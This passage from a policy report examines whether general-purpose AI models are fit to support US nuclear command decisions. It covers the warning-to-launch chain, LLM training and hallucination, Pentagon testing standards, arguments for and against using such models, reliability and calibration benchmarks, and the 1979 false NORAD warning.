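# The suitability of large general-purpose AI models for military and nuclear decision support

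## Nuclear decisions and the AI models offered to support them

Nuclear decision support provides information, forecasts, options and recommendations to the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Computers have been part of this work since the 1950s, when the United States connected its air-defence warning and command centres through one of the first computer networks. In the 2020s armed forces began to use large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies build these models mostly for civilian customers, and a single model can summarise a report, write code or draft a plan. The US military now uses them for office work, intelligence analysis and planning. The officers who run its nuclear forces also want AI to speed up warning and the preparation of options, although they rarely specify what kind of AI they mean.

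Whether a general-purpose model is suitable for nuclear decision support depends on how nuclear decisions are made and how the model produces its answers. The United States publishes more about its nuclear command system than other nuclear-armed states do, so most public debate concerns the American system.

### From a missile launch to a presidential order

The sequence begins with two layers of sensors, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars, at sites including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Software raises an alert when the signals exceed preset thresholds, for example for a strong heat signature or a ballistic path.

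Staff then have to establish whether the alert is real. The United States relies on a rule called "dual phenomenology". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not be enough to produce a warning of attack. The assessment goes to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials can check it against further sources.

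If the warning stands, the President joins an emergency call with the country's top defence officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the President's main military adviser. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on the authority to launch describes what happens next. The advisers describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. The President may also consult allies but needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs in 2021, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

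Planners have written most of the options in advance. A military aide who stays close to the President carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of war plans. The President can choose one of these plans or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. To give an order, the President proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Coded messages then go out to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

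A long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in perhaps half that. If the United States wanted to launch before the attack damaged its weapons or command system, it would have to complete every step from detection to launch in less than the flight time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

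Some nuclear decisions allow more time. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines may survive a first strike, so a president can choose to wait. A nuclear war might also grow out of a conventional one over days, and a president considering using nuclear weapons first might face no incoming missiles. Critics of the prompt-launch option point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and argue that without the option a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack.

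A decision that must be made in ten minutes leaves hardly any time to check an AI-written assessment. A crisis that lasts a week leaves some time to catch mistakes. It also involves a great deal of reading, comparing and drafting, which is much closer to what general-purpose models do for civilian users.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

The people, procedures and systems that carry out these steps are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates, the American system has about 250 separate parts: satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, radio links and receivers. The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions. The first three, situation monitoring, planning and decision-making, cover the work up to the President's choice, and decision support belongs mainly to them. The fourth, force direction, means carrying out, stopping or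 preventing the use of weapons. The fifth, force management, keeps the forces trained, supplied and ready.

Engineers added to the network piece by piece over decades, and it last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising it would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. This modernisation is the main reason the question of AI has come up now, since new hardware and networks give officials a chance to add new software.

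The nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) must let the forces carry out a presidential order under all conditions, and must never allow a launch or detonation that is accidental or lacks presidential authority. Neither requirement prevents a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning. Protection against that error depends on the quality of the warning, assessment and advice, which is where officials propose to use AI.

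Much of the decision support in NC3 is already automated. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list four examples: algorithms that combine sensor data to characterise a threat, systems that track force readiness, command-centre software that presents options and their consequences, and programs that compose an authenticated launch message once a human has decided. None of them decides whether to launch. The newer proposals would add to a process that has long relied on software, and the dispute is over what kind of software to add.

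Saltini and her co-authors also point out that most NC3 systems serve conventional missions as well as nuclear ones, an overlap specialists call entanglement. An AI tool installed for conventional intelligence work could therefore affect the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers, even if nobody connected it to a system labelled nuclear.

### Kinds of model

A narrow model is a model or program built for one defined task. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives an example from missile warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. It cannot summarise an intelligence cable or suggest a response, and its users do not need those functions.

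A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. One example is Google's Gemini, which handles text, images and sound. The Pentagon launched its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, with a version of Gemini in December 2025.

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works mainly by reading and producing text. Most leading LLMs now accept images as well, so the distinction between LLMs and other foundation models has become less clear. OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are LLMs. Researchers with security clearances at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that look after American warheads, have tested these models on advanced research tasks, including nuclear scenarios.

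A domain-adapted model is a language model trained further on material from one field. The American company Scale AI announced a military one, Defense Llama, in November 2024. Scale trained Llama 3, a general model by Meta, further on military doctrine and international humanitarian law, among other texts. Such a model keeps most of the original's breadth, so it has far more in common with ChatGPT than with Northrop's missile-track software, although people call both the model and that software "specialised".

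### How a language model is trained and run

An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. Training finds good values for the weights.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really follows. The usual measure of error is

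L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. The error is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this an immense number of times. A model with a low error must have absorbed a great many facts, because facts help to predict text. But the formula contains no term for truth. It measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote, including what they got wrong.

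A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material. They usually start with examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring method rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Fine-tuning also teaches models to be polite and to refuse some requests. A military developer can use the same methods to teach a model the format of an operations order.

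Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. To run the model, software places the user's question in a working space called the context window, together with any standing instructions and attached documents. The model computes its probabilities, the software selects one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Selection usually involves chance. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i, then the probability of choosing it is

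p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

The temperature setting, T, controls how widely the model's choices are spread across possible tokens. A low value concentrates the choice on the top-scoring tokens, and a high value gives the others a better chance. This is one reason the same question can get different answers on two runs.

Because the model's weights are set during training, a report that arrived this morning can affect the answer only if a person or program puts it into the context window. Many current systems do this automatically by searching a database for relevant documents, or by letting the model issue commands to other programs and feeding the results back to it. People call such a system an agent when it carries out many of these steps in a row without a new human request. The quality of the answer a military user gets therefore depends on the search and the database as much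 as on the model.

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that reads like fact but is false or has no basis in the material the model received. Suppose an analyst attaches six reports on a missile brigade and asks for a summary of the brigade's readiness. None of the reports mentions fuel. The model may still write that the crews have begun fuelling, because such sentences are common in texts about missile brigades on alert. The false sentence will have the same tone and grammar as the accurate ones around it. Better training and attached documents make such errors rarer but do not eliminate them. The missile-track software can also be wrong, but only by accepting a false track or rejecting a real missile, and testers can count both kinds of error.

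### General models in military use in late 2026

The strongest evidence that general-purpose models are in use comes from outside the nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. For office work, GenAI.mil has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Companies have also brought general models onto classified networks. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software firm Palantir announced plans to offer Anthropic's Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies on a system cleared for information up to Secret. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out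 over the terms of use.

American forces have also used AI in combat operations. Scharre and Depp cite its support for intelligence analysis and planning in the operations in Iran. Agahi adds that it greatly shortened targeting time, and treats the strike on a school in Minab during that war as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its adoption of advanced AI while keeping the systems reliable and controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

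The documented uses of AI inside NC3 are more modest. Simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, which treats decision-support tools as a possible later step. Scharre and Depp mention AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The laboratory projects come closest to applying general models to nuclear matters. Besides OpenAI's work, Anthropic has collaborated since 2024 with the agency that oversees the warhead laboratories on a classified evaluation of its models' performance and risks in the nuclear domain. These are research and evaluation projects, though, and a test of a model at Los Alamos is not evidence that a similar model is used in a warning centre.

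STRATCOM has said publicly, in broad terms, what it wants from AI. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until December 2025, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said he wanted AI to cut the time needed to give a president options for carrying out a course of action from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), from the defence news site TWZ, collects his remarks and those of other officers. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the President to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

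Neuman also argued for keeping a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and if the data were corrupt, no one could tell whether the output was sound. On this account, the human's job is to make sure the data are right. But Neuman did not explain how a person under time pressure could spot corruption that the system could not.

Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded Cotton, has continued Cotton's approach. In a 2026 speech to an intelligence-technology conference, Correll said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst, and that at the strategic level it could provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems to model missions quickly. He also conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports that at STRATCOM's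 symposium in August, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems as part of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation effort.

Very little in these statements calls for an LLM in particular. Narrow software can route messages, predict maintenance and track the status of forces. A general model would have more to offer in preparing new options within minutes or drawing a warning from many kinds of intelligence. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology for the latter, which would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss. The project has been announced, but there is no working system yet.

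Some analysts go further and hold that advanced AI is already entering the nuclear system. Saltini and her co-authors call it "highly likely" that integration is under way, citing STRATCOM's statements and the laboratory partnerships. They acknowledge that, because much of NC3 is secret, they infer from public documents where AI has gone or could go. One of their candidates is a naval data link whose manufacturer does not explicitly mention AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, likewise asserts that AI has begun to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, including targeting and decision support, but identifies no particular system. Its argument about indirect influence is better supported, because general models are demonstrably used in intelligence analysis and the wider information environment,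 which shape how leaders interpret a warning.

Outsiders know mainly the structure of the other nuclear-armed states' command systems. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War network. Saltini and her co-authors describe China's as much simpler, with no old hardware to adapt, which would let China introduce new technology faster. India and Pakistan use smaller and more centralised structures. In November 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the pledge does not restrict which software each state uses to inform that decision.

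## What it means for a model to be fit for a decision task

A model is fit for a decision task if a particular system built on it, doing that task under stated conditions, keeps serious errors within a tolerated limit and does better than the alternative. A claim of fitness must therefore include the system, the task, the conditions, the tolerated error and the alternative. "AI is ready for nuclear command" includes none of these, so no test could prove it wrong. A narrower claim might be that a given version of Gemini, with a given glossary of military terms, translates Russian official statements for the night shift at an intelligence centre and gets the meaning wrong in at most one statement in a thousand, and less often than the linguists now on duty. Testers could check this claim on several thousand statements.

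In symbols, a system s is fit for task t under conditions c when

e(s, t, c) ≤ ε and e(s, t, c) < e(a, t, c).

Here e is the share of cases with a serious error, ε is the largest share the user will tolerate, and a is the alternative, which may be another program or the existing staff without a new tool. The first inequality sets an absolute standard, and the second compares the system with the alternative. A system can meet one standard and fail the other, and much of the dispute over general-purpose models is about which standard should determine fitness.

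*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers and officials should stop debating military "AI" as a single category, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. It also argues that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on the context than on the system.

A model's performance can vary greatly with the type of conflict and the terrain. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision scenarios, tested nine language models. Their decisions were best in conventional wars between states and in open or desert terrain, and substantially worse in cities. In the 71 scenarios with a large imbalance of forces, the models frequently abandoned structured military doctrine. A good score in a desert tank battle is therefore weak evidence that a model would perform well in a nuclear crisis.

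Fitness also differs from capability, which is what a model can do at its best, with a well-chosen prompt and perhaps several attempts. A watch officer needs to know how the model performs in ordinary use and how bad its worst answers are. Benchmark rank doesn't establish fitness either, since it only compares models on a fixed set of questions. The top-ranked model may still make too many errors for the task, and a lower-ranked one may be good enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare the problem with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no test for "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West likewise see no reason to expect a model's score on puzzles to predict its performance in command and control.

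### How the Pentagon judges a system

The Pentagon already uses a similar idea in operational testing. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general instruction on such testing, defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in contested and constrained environments. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and keep it there, given factors such as its reliability, safety, training needs and user interface. For a language model, the test of effectiveness would be whether a watch team produces better assessments with the model than without it. A model could pass that test and still be unsuitable, for instance if it needed a data link that an enemy would quickly cut.

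Michael Gilmore, then head of operational testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, told the services in *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010) not to confuse measures of performance with measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance, such as a radar's range, describes the system, while a measure of effectiveness describes whether troops who use the system accomplish the mission. In these terms, a benchmark score is a measure of performance. But Gilmore also warned testers against failing a system that misses some of its parameters yet measurably improves the mission.

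The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with its users, and to find out whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers also need an independent set of test cases that the developers never see. These cases must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and share nothing with the training data. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond accuracy: work on aerial monitoring suggests that models can make overconfident errors, follow instructions inconsistently and offer interpretations that the evidence does not support.

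The December 2024 version of the Pentagon's manual for the operational testing of AI concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, until test procedures for such systems mature. The manual therefore does not apply to the models on GenAI.mil. It is much better suited to software that classifies missile tracks.

### Five support tasks

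*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts proposed military uses of AI into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Nuclear decision support needs a finer division because different tasks produce different errors, which have to be found in different ways. This report divides it into five tasks, from searching documents to recommending a course of action, ordered roughly by how much of the leader's own judgement the output could replace.

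Searching and summarising documents is the most modest decision-support task. An analyst might ask a model to find which of four hundred cables mention a missile brigade, or to cut a long report to a page. Given time, both the analyst and a tester can check the result against the originals.

Warning from sensor data means judging whether satellite and radar signals show an attack. Agahi describes today's warning systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. This task is easier to test than most because it relies on physics. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for tools that make predictions, but exempt cases such as the impact point of a ballistic missile, where the laws are well understood and the data apply directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*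 (2025) records a workshop of 30 specialists who counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least for older, rule-based AI. They saw more risk when they discussed generative AI. Their ranking is open to question, since a false alarm at the wrong moment could do more harm than a badly drafted plan.

Forecasting an adversary's behavior is harder. A model might be asked whether the other side will disperse its mobile launchers tonight, or whether it would interpret a bomber flight as a signal or as preparation for an attack. Some of this uncertainty would remain however much data the model had. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a fair coin, where thousands of tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time but not how the next toss will land. An adversary may also be undecided or trying to deceive.

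A model that drafts and compares courses of action determines which options the leader chooses from. A set of options can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, for example by omitting the option of waiting or listing it last. Wood and colleagues raise the problem of framing effects, in which how a choice is presented changes the decision. The workshop participants placed planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses.

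Recommending one course of action also requires a value judgement. Whether to strike or wait depends partly on how a leader weighs the lives of allies against the risk of a wider war, and no set of test cases contains the right answer to that. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), governments are increasingly considering LLMs for recommending courses of action and for advising commanders up to the level of grand strategy. Peters (2026), who supports AI in the nuclear field, thinks it could help to "understand escalation pathways" but holds in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule still permits AI to make a recommendation, and a president with under ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on.

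### How a small error can reach the President

An error in a modest task can still do serious damage. Suppose that during a crisis a foreign defence ministry announces that its missile forces "may go" to a higher state of readiness if a military exercise continues. A translation model translates this as "have gone". An analyst who does not read the language copies the sentence into a morning summary. A second program, which looks for signs of preparation for war, processes the summary and raises its estimate. Planners respond by moving the slower options down their list. An adviser then tells the President that the other side has raised its alert and that two sources agree, although both depend on the same mistranslated sentence.

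The example is invented, but it shows why document errors are hard to catch. Dual phenomenology protects against a faulty sensor because radar and infrared fail for different reasons. Two reports that repeat the same translation also repeat any error in it, and by the time they reach a command centre, everyone may have forgotten where the sentence came from.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns that seemingly minor errors could have disproportionate consequences once several AI models feed into connected systems. Much of this could happen outside NC3, because intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and ordinary information networks all supply material for nuclear assessments. The people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped this material. Shanahan therefore considers LLMs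 an underestimated risk, even though they seem remote from the nuclear forces. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

Shanahan concedes that some of these effects may differ little from what happened before AI. Human translators also make mistakes, and summaries have always lost their sources. He also judged in September 2025 that LLMs were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved considerably since then, but his point about hidden influence does not depend on how good they are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests eight leading LLMs on nuclear-policy scenarios, raises the same concern. It does not support using LLMs to make nuclear decisions, but notes that they may still shape the information that reaches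 leaders.

A test of fitness has to account for where the model's output goes. One wrong translation in a thousand may be acceptable in a press digest but not in a crisis assessment. The team that builds or buys a translation tool may never learn that the tool's output has reached a nuclear planner.

### The argument against general-purpose models

Critics of general-purpose models in nuclear decision support rarely set out their case in full, but it can take this form:

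1. A tool that supports nuclear decisions must be shown to fail very rarely.
2. Showing this requires a bounded task and realistic test cases.
3. General-purpose models do not have a bounded task, and nuclear crises do not supply enough realistic test cases.
4. So nobody can show that a general-purpose model is fit to support nuclear decisions.

Shanahan takes the strictest form of the first premise, writing that the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations is "absolute". No human or machine meets that standard, so a usable one needs a numerical limit. Khlaaf and Myers West want society to set the limit, through its elected representatives and regulators, before engineers test against it. They follow the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year per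 10,000 people, with a design target of one per 100 million. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now choose both the limits and the tests.

The second premise comes from the same tradition. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how engineers write a "safety case", which sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system's risks are tolerable when people use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Without both, engineers could not tell what the evidence must show. The Pentagon's demand for independent and operationally representative test data also supports this premise.

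Critics can support the third premise with the work of Probasco and colleagues, who object to products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Users of such a product are likely to use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published a version of the same research, adds that the scarcity of data about war limits what an AI system can predict about it. Data about nuclear crises are even scarcer than data about war in general.

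The third premise is the easiest to attack because a model with broad abilities can be given one narrow job. Probasco and colleagues find nothing inherently inappropriate in using LLMs for decision support if developers scope them carefully to a defined set of tasks. Translating official statements is a bounded task with plenty of realistic test cases, unlike forecasting what a nuclear adversary will do. The argument is therefore much stronger against forecasts and recommendations than against document work, although the mistranslated announcement shows that these uses are hard to keep apart.

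The conclusion also concerns whether a model's reliability can be demonstrated, and a model might be highly reliable even if no one can show it. Safety engineers would still keep such a model out, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to install a system.

### The argument for general-purpose models

Supporters start from the work that staff have to do in a crisis:

1. Nuclear crises are novel and involve many kinds of material at once.
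2. Narrow models cannot handle such material.
3. A tool need only improve on what the staff would do without it.
4. So a general-purpose model can be fit for this work even if it makes mistakes.

Probasco and colleagues give good support for the first premise, though they are not enthusiastic about all-purpose tools. Senior commanders have to combine constantly changing information about their own forces and the enemy's with geography, weather, time delays and politics. A nuclear crisis would add the private messages and public threats of leaders who may never have faced one before.

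Companies such as Palantir and Scale AI have implied the second premise by advertising tools that rely on the flexibility of LLMs. The premise is plausible for any single narrow model, since missile-track software cannot read a speech, but less plausible for a combination of models. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, in which computer-vision models examine images, language software processes text and other models handle other streams of data. Users can set rules that trigger alerts and ask questions in plain English. Such a system covers many kinds of material without relying on one model for everything. It is less clear whether it can also draw a sound conclusion from all of that material together.

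Gilmore's memo gives the third premise some official support because it treats measurable improvement in the mission as evidence of effectiveness. The existing alternative to AI may also be poor. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few adequately validated models of military operations other than physics-based ones, and commanders receive the unvalidated models anyway. Some of the workshop participants thought AI could offset human bias and present a more balanced analysis.

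Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as an acceptable limit because AI systems fail in distinctly and unpredictably different ways from humans. Suppose a staff makes ten mistakes a month and colleagues catch nine, while a model makes three and nobody catches any. The model has the better average, but more of its errors reach the commander.

The argument also assumes that general-purpose models perform better than the staff, which its supporters have yet to establish. Testing this requires realistic cases, so the rarity of nuclear crises is a problem for supporters as well as critics. War games can compare teams with and without a model, but the players know the threat is not real.

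The two arguments are compatible, because a model could help a staff make fewer mistakes and still fall short of the reliability that Shanahan or Khlaaf and Myers West would demand. Whether to install it would then depend on which standard the government adopts and how much harm it expects from doing without the model.

### Proposals for a risk framework

In February 2025 the workshop participants knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. Officials often present AI as a way to give a president more time to decide. The workshop report recommends that, before adopting AI, they compare it with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology, which might provide that time at lower risk. It adds that AI could even shorten the time available if faster analysis encourages leaders to decide faster.

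A separate memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of nuclear warheads. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency responsible for warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write the assessment, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. It would cover three kinds of failure. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of it classified. They would observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure to see whether they trust the model too much. They would also attack the system to see how the software and its users respond.

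The memo also proposes bringing DARPA and the AI office into the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that coordinates warhead and weapons programmes, so that it considers AI risks alongside other modernisation decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of "fail-safe" reviews that take AI into account.

Any such scheme needs experienced testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that staff cuts ordered in May 2025 had reduced the central test office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some officers told the auditors that they were now responsible for programmes outside their expertise. The Federation's memo sets no maximum failure rate, so someone would have to choose one before the proposed tests could be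 used to approve or reject a model.

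## How reliable a model must be and whether that can be shown

To choose a maximum failure rate, officials must first decide what counts as a failure. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. For a decision-support model, a failure is an error serious enough to mislead the person who relies on it. This excludes a clumsy sentence in a summary but may include a wrong word about whether missile crews have begun fuelling.

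Average accuracy measures the share of questions a model gets right, but not which questions it gets wrong or how much those errors matter. Suppose two models each read 10,000 intelligence reports and misread 100 of them, so both are 99% accurate. One misreads only reports with an unusual date format, so a clerk can set those aside. The other misreads reports at random, and in one of them it mistakes a training launch for an attack.

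*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a fuller definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. The definition covers whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands rewording and technical faults, whether its confidence helps users foresee its failures, and how much harm those failures do. The paper leaves harm out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also says that most AI agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

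Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. So does a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, though nobody would call it reliable. Its confidence would not even help an analyst decide which answers to check, since it never varies. For that, a model needs what researchers call discrimination: it must state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly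 chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

### What the best current models achieve

Factual recall has improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025 the best models scored barely above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong, judging by figures from Artificial Analysis (2026). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong.

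Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate on the same test. It gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. But a model can also keep this rate low by declining often. Even LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of only 8%. An intelligence staff would also want to know how often a model answers correctly, because one with a low hallucination rate may still be little help.

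A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well AI agents answered questions when some of the evidence was presented cleanly and some was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% stated confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. An officer who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would have accepted nearly all of its answers, and almost one in five of those would have been wrong. Claude Fable 5's confidence came close to matching its accuracy on clean evidence and was slightly too high on buried evidence.

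Four AI agents all made the opposite error in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). They were underconfident, as the teams they picked won more often than they predicted. Yet *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found every model it tested overconfident when forecasting scientific developments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions but exceeded it by about 20 and 29 percentage points on the two kinds of forecast. A military user therefore cannot measure a model's overconfidence on one task and apply the same correction to another.

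A model can predict which problems it will solve better than chance, but not well enough to replace checking its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the estimates separated successes from failures with a discrimination score of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. Such estimates would help a mathematician decide which proof to read first, but given one success and one failure, they would rank the failure higher more than a quarter of the time.

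For longer tasks, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, partly because agreement between runs stayed low. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on simulated customer service but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

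METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. METR does not publish a figure for 99% because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Its suite, enlarged in January (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It expects success at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but that is an extrapolation, and most of the tasks are in software.

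None of these tests used nuclear intelligence, and many of their questions are deliberately hard, so they give only a rough idea of how often leading models make mistakes. The models make a significant number of errors per hundred difficult questions. For warning of an attack, even one error in a thousand can be far too many.

### False warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the President's emergency command aircraft, without the President on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack.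 NORAD was using it to test its computers, and it somehow entered the live warning display. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The alarm was recognized as false because other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned this one minute before he meant to call the President. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether that night-time exchange took place.

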